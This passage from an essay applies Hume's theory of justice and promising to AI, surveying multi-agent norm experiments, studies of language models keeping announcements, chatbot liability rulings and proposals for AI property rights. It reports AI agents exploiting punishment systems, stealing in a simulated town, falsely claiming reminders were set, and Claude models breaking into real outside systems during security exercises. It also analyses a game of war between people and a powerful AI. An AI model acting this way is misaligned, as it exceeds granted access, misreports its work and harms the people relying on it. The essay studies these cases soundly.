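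In an invented example, such an agent starts out giving the rule a probability of 5%. It expects others to walk past ripe apples on marked land nine times in ten if the rule exists, and one time in five if it doesn't. Each time the agent sees someone walk past, it multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 4.5. The probability rises to about 19% after one sighting, 52% after two and 96% after four.

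A newcomer that watched three experienced agents learned most of their five rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from rewards alone may need millions. But by the end, only about a third of the rules it accepted were real, and nobody followed the rest. For instance, the others kept the river fairly clean, so newcomers concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. Newcomers also often missed the rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples, because the farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and seldom succeeded.

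Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with ignorant young ones, a few at a time, so that the generations overlapped as Hume says human ones do. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. In a separate test, three agents that began without any rules came to agree on some, though many were useless.

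The expectation that others will comply helps sustain the rules here, as it does in Hume, but interest does not, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave each agent an internal penalty for breaking any rule it believed in. An agent like this will keep a rule that benefits nobody, which they suggest is why so many useless rules took hold. They also wrote the list of 68 possible rules, so an agent could recognise a rule of property but not invent one.

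### Societies of language models

In 2025 and 2026, much of this research moved to language models, which don't need a list of rules because they can propose their own. In an experiment by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, 2025), agents run by language models shared a fishing lake. Each agent decided how hard to fish, could punish another at some loss to itself, and saw how some of the others were doing. Each then proposed a rule, and the group voted on the proposals. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

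Gupta and colleagues didn't tell the models how their choices affected their payoffs. A model that recognises a standard game may repeat a strategy from its training text instead of working one out.

Groups that could neither vote nor see others' results lasted about 16 rounds on average. Seeing results without voting hardly helped, perhaps because agents copied whoever had just caught the most fish. With voting alone, groups that started with selfish instructions lasted about 38 rounds. When the fish bred quickly, groups run by DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while groups run by GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 usually ended at around 30. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the ranking of models is less interesting than the effect of voting.

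A publicly announced vote is closer to Pufendorf's agreement than to Hume's example of two men falling into rhythm at the oars, although no agent promised to obey the result. Gupta and colleagues built in the vote, the power to punish, and an initial attitude for each agent, such as a wish to preserve the lake for future generations. Hiding the payoffs makes it harder for a model to repeat a memorized answer, but it can't remove what the model learned in training about lakes and overfishing. The experiment therefore shows that a common rule can help agents already trained on what rules are for, but it can't show how the first rule arose.

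Agents can also use punishment as a weapon, as they did in the orchard. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement systems to get ahead of competitors, without being trained or told to. Better-designed systems resisted this in three simulated environments. The same difficulty arises with Hume's magistrates, who have both the power to punish and interests of their own.

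### Measuring what agents expect

A group may share a lake peacefully because its members expect restraint from one another, or merely because they imitate one another. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to tell these apart by questioning the agents. Twelve agents played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent received 10 tokens and could contribute any number to a common fund, which grew by 60% and was then shared equally, so each token returned only 0.4 to the agent that contributed it. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 16 tokens, but an agent that kept its tokens while the other three contributed all of theirs ended up with 22. Hume described the same problem among a thousand neighbours trying to drain a meadow.

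After each round, the experimenters privately asked each agent how much others typically paid and how much it was acceptable to pay, then included the agent's answers in its instructions for the next round. Merely asking raised payments in all four models tested, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. The agents came to agree on both questions, though more closely on what others typically paid than on what was acceptable. An agent that had paid less than it called acceptable tended to pay more in the next round.

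The experimenters also replaced four of the twelve agents with new ones that expected only half as much. When they did this after 20 rounds, the newcomers almost matched the others within five rounds, but when they did it after only 10, some of the difference remained.

This experiment comes closest of all these to testing Hume's definition, because it checks for shared expectations as well as matching behaviour. It still tests only part of the definition, since an agent can think a payment acceptable without knowing that the others think so too. The instructions also contributed to the results, because they told each agent how much weight to give to fairness and invited it to consider what the group seemed to expect. The four models were small, dated from 2024, and had all learned from human text what it means to do one's share. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that an agent's answers aren't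 direct evidence of what its model represents internally.

### Rules nobody has written about

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, reduced the influence of human text by choosing 48 arbitrary rules, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer joined two established agents discussing difficult exam questions. The established agents shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its messages followed their rule. Otherwise they replied "No response", without explaining why. The newcomer had good reason to learn the rule, because it got more answers right with their help.

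A newcomer with only a record of its last ten discussions almost never learned the rule, even when it used a strong model such as Claude Sonnet. It did much better with an extra component that analyzed the established agents' messages and edited the newcomer's messages to match, though the results varied widely with the kind of rule.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these as well, and the better they were at following the rule, the more habits they copied. In one case the rule was only to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer described it as also requiring a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". In another test, messages were limited to 200 words, and the habits used up many of them, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers still copied the habits, and got worse at both following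 the rule and answering the questions. Small children also copy pointless actions, but less so when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

The newcomer is much like a child born into one of Hume's conventions. To learn justice, the child has to distinguish what his neighbours happen to do from what they would blame him for not doing. If they all whistle on the way to work and all leave one another's coats alone, he needs to know that only the whistling is optional. The newcomers had an interest in learning this distinction and saw the penalties, yet still confused the two kinds of behaviour. Wynn and colleagues supplied the rule and the agents that enforced it, so their experiment concerns joining a convention rather than starting one.

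### Towns with laws against theft

In *Emergence World* (May 2026), the company Emergence AI described five simulated towns in which agents could steal from one another. It was a demonstration of the company's own platform, and the figures for each town come from a single run that the company considered representative. Each town had ten agents, which had to earn energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still allowed some of these acts. Four towns each ran on one language model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models.

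| Model running the town | Recorded crimes | How the run went |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about 4 days |
| Mixture | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising after 15 days |

The low figure for GPT-5-mini is weak evidence of good behaviour, since its agents failed to look after themselves and there were soon none left to steal from. The peace in the Claude town isn't evidence of a convention either, because the designers banned theft before the agents arrived and Claude's developer had already trained it to behave well. According to *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's longer paper on the towns, agents could pass new rules with 70% of the vote. The agents in the Claude town voted in favour 98%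 of the time, so they did little of the bargaining one might expect among people with competing interests.

The mixed town is more interesting for Hume's theory because agents running on Claude stole and intimidated others there, though they had committed no crimes when they lived only with one another. Hume's two explanations of why theft spreads, imitation and the fear of being a dupe, both fit what happened, and Emergence AI makes no claim about the cause. The newcomers' behaviour in Wynn and colleagues' study suggests that imitation could be enough. An experiment could test this by putting a Claude agent among neighbours who stole from one another but never from it. If the agent refrained from stealing only on condition that others left its goods alone, it would have no reason to start, but if it copied its neighbours, it would steal anyway.

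## Whether AI systems can make promises

Human writing is full of promises, so language models can produce the words "I promise" wherever a person might. On Hume's account, those words bind a person because he uses them to express a resolution and accepts that others will stop trusting him if he doesn't keep it. A speaker who makes a promise therefore has to meet roughly four conditions:

1. He uses words that the hearer takes as binding.
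2. He is able to do what he says he will do.
3. He lasts long enough for people to trust him again or refuse to.
4. He cares about losing their trust.

The American philosopher John Searle stated the condition about ability more explicitly than Hume did, holding that a promise presupposes that the speaker can perform the act. Hume's account also requires it, since otherwise nobody could rely on a speaker's words.

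Whether an AI system meets these conditions depends on what we count as the system. The *model* is the set of numbers that training produces, and a company may run thousands of copies of it at once. A *running agent* is one copy working on a particular conversation or task, with its own instructions, tools and history. The *deployer* is the company that offers the agent to customers, often after buying the model from someone else. If an airline's chatbot writes "we will refund your ticket", the running agent produces the words, but only the airline can pay the refund.

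| Condition | Model | Running agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding words | Produces none until someone runs it | Yes, if the hearer takes them seriously | Yes, if the agent speaks for it |
| Ability | None until someone runs it | Only with the right tools | Usually |
| Lasting | Months or years | Sometimes only until its reply ends | Usually |
| Caring about trust | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, because it can lose customers |

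### Announcements in games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether nine language models would do what they had publicly announced. The models played six single-round games. The experimenters told a model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its real choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29.4% for one of the Qwen models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

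Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models, which had not written them, and tested every possible combination, including some that no sensible player would choose. In one game, each player picks an effort from 0 to 5, receives $3 for each unit of the *lowest* effort anyone makes, and pays $2 for each unit of their own. A model might learn that it had announced 5 and everyone else had announced 0. It would lose $10 if it kept to 5, but switching to 0 would avoid the loss and hurt nobody. When models could gain without harming the group, they did so in 72.9% of cases, but when the gain came at the group's expense, they took it in only 38.4%.

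So the 56.6% isn't a rate of broken promises in Hume's sense. The models had expressed no resolution, and they had no future rounds in which anyone could refuse to trust them. They had also been instructed to maximise their own payoff. A person in this position could fairly say he had promised nothing. Shi and colleagues argue that models which abandon assigned commitments would probably abandon their own too, but this wouldn't be a safe inference about people, because in Vanberg's experiment people were more likely to help when the promise was their own.

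The study shows that telling a model it has announced something often gives it too little reason to do it. A second model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 departures from announcements, and most of the nine models usually did not acknowledge that their choice differed from what they had announced. Hume thought that giving one's word creates a new motive. The study found little sign of one, although the models had to give only brief reasons.

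In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent planned privately, announced what it would do, and then chose. Afterwards it rated its trust in each of the others and saw those ratings in the next round. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which now have more capable successors or rivals.

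How often a model kept its word depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke an announcement in the game about effort, but it broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where someone had to volunteer to take a loss. Where models broke their announcements most often, their private plans had usually included doing so.

Models differed most clearly in a game in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, and the expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner ends up with 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But whatever the others do, a diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, because he pays only a fifth of the extra cost.

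A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged a payoff of 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gaps lasted all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama treated the others' announcements as binding, and ordered the cheap dish when the others announced they would. GPT and Claude treated announcements as *cheap talk*, game theorists' term for statements that don't directly affect payoffs and commit nobody.

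This is a little generous to Llama, because when all five diners ran on it, they ordered something other than what they had announced 98.4% of the time. They announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they all did well, but they can't have regarded their announcements as binding. Still, the mixed groups clearly lacked a shared understanding of what an announcement committed anyone to, and without one they had no convention of promising. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, and Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

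When GPT and Claude played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, and their trust in one another had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. They still earned only 2 each. They had learned to predict their own conduct honestly, which is useful, but a promise is also supposed to give the speaker a new motive, and a farmer who truthfully announces that he won't help with the harvest doesn't gain one.

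### Promises an agent can't keep

A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow at 9" may be unable to, because many chatbots run only when the user sends a message. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an *empty commitment*. It differs from an ordinary broken promise because anyone who knows the chatbot's tools can tell, as soon as it replies, that it won't do what it said. A related failure is writing "Done! Reminder set" when the chatbot has set no reminder.

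In October, Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests of this kind to four small models that anyone can download and run. Without tools or a description of how they were running, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made empty commitments in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed less often (4.4%), mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked.

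These figures are somewhat uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and sometimes counted a reply as a failure when human readers didn't. Even if the judge was wrong in every such case, the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time. The researchers also wrote about half the requests themselves. On requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%.

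The easiest remedy was to tell the models that they ran only when the user wrote, remembered nothing from earlier conversations, and couldn't contact anyone. This cut the small models' failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. When the models had a tool for scheduling reminders, they failed in only 14.8% of replies, and telling them these facts made no further difference. They sometimes promised a reminder without ever using the tool. Stricter instructions to use the tool or refuse led them to refuse some reminders they could have set.

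The ability to keep a promise therefore belongs to the running agent, not the model. The same model can keep a promise to send a reminder in one company's app but not in another's. It also can't commit other people to doing something. A support chatbot that writes "a colleague will call you back" hasn't arranged a call unless it can pass the request to someone.

### Losing trust

If the reminder never comes, the user can refuse to trust the speaker again, but that penalty means little when the running agent stopped at the end of the conversation. Like the farmer who is about to sell his farm and leave, such an agent has nothing to lose by breaking its word. An agent with a lasting memory and a name that users recognise is better placed to make promises, because users can find it again and hold its record against it.

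A model lasts longer than any one copy of it, and users who have had trouble with one copy may well distrust the others. But the copy they distrust usually isn't the one that broke the promise, and it may have no record of what happened. The deployer can also replace the model without telling anyone. If users blame the deployer and take their business elsewhere, the deployer will notice the penalty.

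A similar difficulty arises over whether chatbots can make assertions. In a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn suppose that assertion may require a penalty for false statements, namely a loss of credibility that is bad for the speaker. They conclude that the chatbots they consider don't qualify, because nothing is good or bad for a system that has no interests of its own.

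This is very close to Hume's condition about caring, but his account may require less than theirs. The penalty matters to a hearer because it gives the speaker a motive to perform. If the prospect of losing trust reliably led an agent to keep its word, the hearer could rely on that agent even if the loss was not bad *for* it. The July games offer only weak evidence of this. In groups made up entirely of Claude agents, every agent broke its announcement about dinner in the first round, and 6% did in the second, after they had seen the results and rated one another. Shi and colleagues caution that the models may have been responding to features of the prompt. The agents might also have changed course because of their payoffs, without any regard for trust.

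### Who makes a chatbot's promise

One view is that a chatbot's "promise" isn't a promise. Philosophers call promising, asserting and ordering *speech acts*, because people do these things by speaking, and many hold that a speech act requires an intention that a language model seems to lack. Cousens points out in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games* that, on this view, people would gradually lose the ability to promise by email. We often can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote an email, so we couldn't be confident that any emailed promise was real.

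Cousens would rather drop the requirement of intention. He suggests that the force of an utterance depends on how it changes the "conversational score", David Lewis's term for a running record of what has happened in a conversation. If I write that I'll deliver your chairs on Friday, the score now includes my commitment, whatever I intended. Hume partly agrees, because he thought a man who secretly makes no resolution is still bound by his words. But he made an exception for someone who doesn't know what the words mean, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model knows this.

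A second view is that the company speaks through the chatbot. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel call a chatbot's utterances "proxy speech acts" on behalf of its designers, and say that people, companies and other groups bear the ultimate responsibility for them. Philip Nickel thinks it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, though he allows that sometimes nobody may be responsible.

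Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner and whose manual warns that it will make mistakes for the first year. You tell it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and you come home to cold food. Amazon didn't choose Alexa's words and couldn't have predicted them, and the device isn't defective, because it is still learning. You seem to have a complaint but nobody you can properly address it to. Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*, and prefers to fill it by widening our idea of responsibility so that the chatbot can be responsible.

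He argues that we have no other way to describe what the chatbot does, since words like "promise" and "apologise" already imply that someone is answerable. This isn't very convincing, because people also say that a barometer promises rain, and nobody holds it answerable if the day is dry. The warning in the manual also matters, because if Amazon has told you not to rely on the assistant yet, you have less reason to take its words as binding, and it is less clear that anyone has promised you dinner.

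Löhr's point about control is stronger, because it seems unfair to bind a company to words that nobody there chose. Hume would probably ask which rule makes promises most useful. If a company could disown whatever its chatbot wrote, customers would have to check every answer with a human, and the chatbot would be of little use to the company or its customers.

### What courts have decided

Most courts that have considered such cases have reasoned similarly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia heard a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel.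 Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the reduced fare.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The company had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

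The tribunal found *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning that Air Canada carelessly gave false information and Moffatt reasonably relied on it. It did not find that the company had made a promise. But the damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, so the result was much the same as if Air Canada had kept a promise.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, considered whether a company controls what its chatbot says, in a judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. A cosmetic treatment company's chatbot had falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The court agreed that no human decided on each answer, but held that the company had decided to use the chatbot and could control it, since it had easily stopped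 the false answers after a complaint. The court also refused to assume that customers distrust chatbots, reasoning that the company would hardly have installed one if they did. It allowed an appeal.

Later that month, a Munich court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable for false claims about companies in its AI search summaries, because the summaries were Google's own content. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the ruling as the kind of accountability people need. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), no American court appeared to have decided a similar case by June, but a California law of 2025 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

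All these cases were about false information. In December 2025, China's Hangzhou Internet Court considered something more like a promise, and decided the other way. A user surnamed Liang had found a mistake in a general-purpose chatbot's answer about a university. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, quotes the chatbot's reply: "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." The chatbot also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court, so he did, for 9,999 yuan.

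The court held that an AI system has no legal standing to express a binding intention. It also found that the chatbot was not the developer's agent or messenger, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on its offer, as lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (CTILS, 2026). Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that he had not shown any actual harm.

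The Hangzhou and Air Canada decisions can be reconciled. An airline provides a chatbot to answer questions about its fares, so customers have good reason to treat the answers as the airline's. A developer that offers a chatbot for every subject, with warnings about mistakes, hasn't invited anyone to treat the chatbot's wagers as the developer's own. Hume's exception for promises made in jest is similar.

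Harder cases lie in between. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British shop owner's report that a chatbot offered a customer 80% off, and that the customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The article appeals to *apparent authority*, the legal principle that a business must honour a deal if it led the customer reasonably to believe that whoever made the deal was acting for the business. The chatbot was there to deal with customers, but shops rarely give 80% off an order that large, and a customer who realised that the offer must be a mistake would have a much weaker claim than Moffatt did.

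## What Hume's conventions could give a trained AI

Courts can make an airline honour what its chatbot said, but this gives the chatbot no reason to keep its word or to leave other people's property alone. Hume thought people have such reasons because they gain from the rules of justice and sympathise with anyone injustice hurts. An AI system took no part in making these rules, and it may neither gain from them nor feel sympathy.

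On Hume's view, an AI's absence when the rules began matters little, because nearly everyone lives under rules that began before they were born. A language model knows these rules unusually well, since it has learned from an enormous written record of people making and breaking bargains. But for Hume, people have duties under old rules because those rules now protect them and the people around them, and it is less clear that the rules protect an AI.

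### An agent with nothing to lose

In Hume's convention, I leave your goods alone provided that you leave mine alone. An AI agent that manages a customer's bank account can't make this bargain for itself, because it has no goods. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law an AI can't make an enforceable contract, and its owner can take whatever it earns. The learning agents in the simulated orchard had apples to gain, but an agent with nothing to gain has no interest in keeping the rules, and so no natural obligation to be just.

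An AI with no wants of its own could still need such an obligation, because it could be partial to its user. Hume thought a man's generosity toward his own family was almost as great an obstacle to society as his selfishness. Similarly, an AI agent might copy a rival company's files because they would help it finish a job for its user.

People can still agree among themselves on what AI agents may do, and punish the companies whose agents break the rules. This would be a convention in Hume's sense, but the agents would have no part in it, just as cattle had no part in the British law against cruelty to them. It would give the companies a reason to build honest agents without giving the agents a reason to be honest.

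A lack of sympathy affects the moral obligation instead, because Hume thought our approval of justice comes from sympathy. A language model can work out from a message that the writer is angry. In Hume's terms, this is something like having an idea of anger, which sympathy would have to enliven into anger itself. Nobody knows whether anything like that enlivening happens in a language model. If it doesn't, the model has no obvious source of disapproval for a theft that doesn't harm it. It also has no obvious reason to care what people think of it, because Hume traced the love of reputation to sympathy as well.

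If an AI feels little sympathy, that may affect its conduct less than its moral approval, since Hume relied more on upbringing than on sympathy to make people reliably honest. If training could do the same for an AI, the AI might behave honestly without feeling much.

### Training as a kind of upbringing

Training resembles upbringing in some ways. A developer can reward a model for honest answers until it gives them in new situations, much as a child who has learned to dislike theft still dislikes it when he has a chance to steal. But Hume thought teaching could only extend feelings that people already had, and that without those feelings, words like "honourable" would mean nothing.

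Language models are a difficult case for this argument because they use words such as "dishonourable" fluently. They may have acquired the materials second-hand, since a model learns from human writing how people praise and blame one another before a developer starts to teach it honesty, and the developer may only be extending that. Or a model may learn where people use the words without acquiring anything like the feelings behind them. Either way, it would call theft dishonourable where people do, but its behaviour would differ between the two cases when stealing was the easiest way to do what someone had asked.

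The parents Hume describes teach a child to be honest partly because honesty will be useful to him, while a company trains a model mainly for the sake of its customers, the public and itself. *Governing AI through character*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's published documents about its AI model Claude, calls it "moral compression" when a company turns many conflicting moral views into a short list of principles or a score. The company chooses the principles and decides which of the model's disagreements count as good judgement and which as misalignment, meaning aims or conduct the company doesn't want. Parents have similar power over a child for a while, but he soon meets neighbours who were brought up differently.

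### Whose sword is it?

Models have learned much of what people think about property. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 property disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 language-model configurations. In one dispute, a person makes a sword out of someone else's iron. Each person or model divided 100 points among the rival claimants.

Suppose I give the swordsmith 70 points and you give him 50. One of us would have to move 20 points to match the other, so our answers are 0.8 similar. On this scale, the average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models.

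Models agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other, but models agreed with one another much more. One group of people gave the swordsmith about 14 points and another gave him about 70, while the models converged on 70. In a dispute about a shared tent, some people divided it almost equally and others gave the buyer all of it. The models converged on 70 points for the buyer, which matched neither group.

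Models also responded differently from people to the details of the disputes. When the material was gold instead of grass, people gave the maker 43 fewer points, but models gave him only 21 fewer. In disputes where other people recognised a later holder as the owner, models gave him about 16 more points, while people gave him about 4 fewer. Hume might have agreed more with the models' ratings there, since he thought property depends on what people generally accept. But the disputes differed in several ways at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one detail.

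These results suggest that models have learned many of the connections between people and things that Hume attributed to the imagination. They don't show that a model has any motive to respect property. A sensible knave is also an excellent judge of who owns what, because he needs to know which rules he is breaking and what his neighbours will notice. Xiao and colleagues say they have not tested whether a model's judgements guide its behaviour.

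Julia Haas and colleagues drew a related distinction in *Nature* in 2026 between *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and *moral competence*, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One of those colleagues, the philosopher Joshua May, explains the distinction in UAB Reporter (2026). A model trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them can perform well by repeating that material. Models have even given opposite answers to the same question when researchers asked for a short reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

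Haas and colleagues want tests that vary both the details that matter and those that don't. A model's judgment of a man who lies to his wife should depend on whether he is keeping a surprise party secret, but not on whether he lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, similarly object to tests in which a model only has to predict the popular verdict. May doubts that current systems have moral competence. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, question the pessimistic conclusions of other recent research.

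Even a morally competent model might lack the motive Hume was looking for. A man can understand exactly why he ought to repay a loan and still prefer to keep the money, so his actions are better evidence of his motives than his words.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four security exercises, after being told they had no internet access. In the worst case, the model disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real, though it was trying to finish its task and didn't conceal what it had done. Anthropic also mentions a model that justified fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier called this unethical.

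The models in the security exercises behaved rather like Hume's fathers, with a task in place of a family.

### AI too weak to claim justice

A company can usually alter or delete its models whenever it likes, and the models can do little about it. They are in much the same position as Hume's weak creatures, except that nobody knows whether they feel resentment. If they feel nothing, they may not need protection. If they can suffer, Hume's theory requires people to treat them humanely but gives them no rights.

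Salib and Goldstein doubt that humanity would protect AIs very well. They point to factory farms, where people mistreat animals that can plainly suffer. A right not to be shut down would be a gift, because people would lose whatever the AI gained, so the AI would have good reason to suspect that people would take the right back when it became a burden.

They propose instead that advanced AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. This would give an AI a stake in the rules, which it now lacks, whether or not it is conscious. But their argument is about human safety, so it applies only to an AI strong enough to be dangerous. They say that giving these rights to weaker systems would make little difference to the risk, so an AI too weak to threaten anyone would still depend on people's kindness.

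### Trading with a dangerous stranger

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goals conflict with ours and which could win a war against us, but not with certainty or without serious losses. In their model, people and the AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave one another alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better at peace than at war. They can't solve this with a contract not to fight, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

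A right to better treatment may not solve the problem either. Suppose people could get 5,000 by exploiting an AI that didn't resist. The AI would need more than 1,000 of this to prefer obedience to war, and people would need to keep more than 3,000 to do better than by leaving it alone. Giving the AI 1,500 would satisfy both sides. But if exploiting it brought in only 3,999, no division would satisfy both.

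Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking. An attack would also end the trade.

Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally only mean more trades were needed. This isn't quite right, because if the two sides are too impatient, no number of trades is enough. If *d* is again the weight each side gives to the next trade, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which reaches 5,000 only when *d* is at least 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, trade is worth only 3,000 however long it continues. But this is a small problem if the two sides trade often. If they value next year 95% as much as this year, about 86 trades a year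 would be enough.

Trust is a bigger problem. Salib and Goldstein recognise that they have turned the conflict into a stag hunt, in which each side should trade only if it trusts the other not to attack. How confident an AI would need to be depends on what trade is worth to it in the long run:

| Value of trade to the AI | How likely people must be to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | More than 99.9% |
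| 6,000 | More than 50% |
| 10,000 | More than about 17% |

The same figures apply to people deciding whether to trust the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AIs legal rights would itself help, because it would signal that people intend to cooperate.

It would also be difficult in practice to decide who would hold the rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) mentions a pilot scheme in which Greenblatt and Fish offered Claude a reward by giving money to a charity it chose. It suggests that such incentives might be more stable if Claude could hold assets in its own name. But it points out that even one running copy of an AI may use servers in several countries. If one copy signs a contract and another spends the money, a court would have to decide whether they were the same party.

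The strongest objection is that an AI could use its property to become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but reply that such an AI would have attacked anyway without rights. At worst, they argue, the rights delay the war, though they admit that the delay could make the war harder to win. They would also attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to disclose how the AI uses its computing power. They would not give the AI a right to reproduce or a general right to privacy.

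This reply depends on the assumption that war would otherwise be almost certain. If people could have controlled the AI without giving it property, or chosen not to build it, granting it rights might well make them less safe. The duties also depend on courts, which an AI has less reason to fear as it grows stronger. Companies are openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of work, so an AI that no longer needs us is not a remote possibility.

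### Artificial allies

In a 2022 lecture, the American philosopher Peter Railton hoped that people and AI systems could have a closer relationship than trade supervised by a court. He suggested that they might form "communities of trust and cooperation", with the AI systems as allies. It might be enough for the AI systems to notice things like harm and unfairness and respond appropriately. They wouldn't need self-consciousness or moral emotions.

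This idea is attractive to anyone who doubts that an AI can feel sympathy. Railton supports it with the example of programs that play chess or identify objects in pictures. These programs learned which features were important, and did better than earlier programs that relied on features hand-coded by human experts.

Railton thinks an ally would also need some independence. Children of three or four will sometimes refuse when an adult tells them to hurt someone. He thinks this is part of why they can be trusted, because a child who doesn't think for himself will copy whatever the people around him do. The Claude agents that turned to theft in the mixed town needed more of this independence. But an AI that can refuse a bad order can also refuse a good one, and Railton concedes that the benefits of independence can't be separated from this risk.

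A more serious objection is that the chess programs explain only how an AI might learn to *notice* unfairness. A chess program learns to spot a weak position because its training rewards it for winning. An AI could just as easily learn to spot unfair bargains in order to profit from them. Railton accepts that children build on a highly evolved psychology, which already disposes them to share. An AI would have to get a similar disposition from its training, so his proposal also works only if training can do more than Hume thought teaching could.

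### AI too strong to need restraint

Even an AI that did everything better than people might gain by trading with them. Suppose an hour of its time is worth 100 to it, and it could repair a server in that hour. A person would take ten hours but do the job for 20. The AI gains 80 by hiring the person and spending the hour on something else. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, and Salib and Goldstein think it could make trade worthwhile long after AI has overtaken us at every task.

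But suppose that the land and energy needed to keep the person alive for those ten hours would be worth 150 to the AI. It would do better to take them and repair the server itself, if it could do so without losing much in a fight. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and stop being short of energy. That may be so, but our safety would then depend on which resources the AI was short of. An AI that had no use for us would be like Hume's beings who can each survive alone, and would have no natural obligation to leave us anything.

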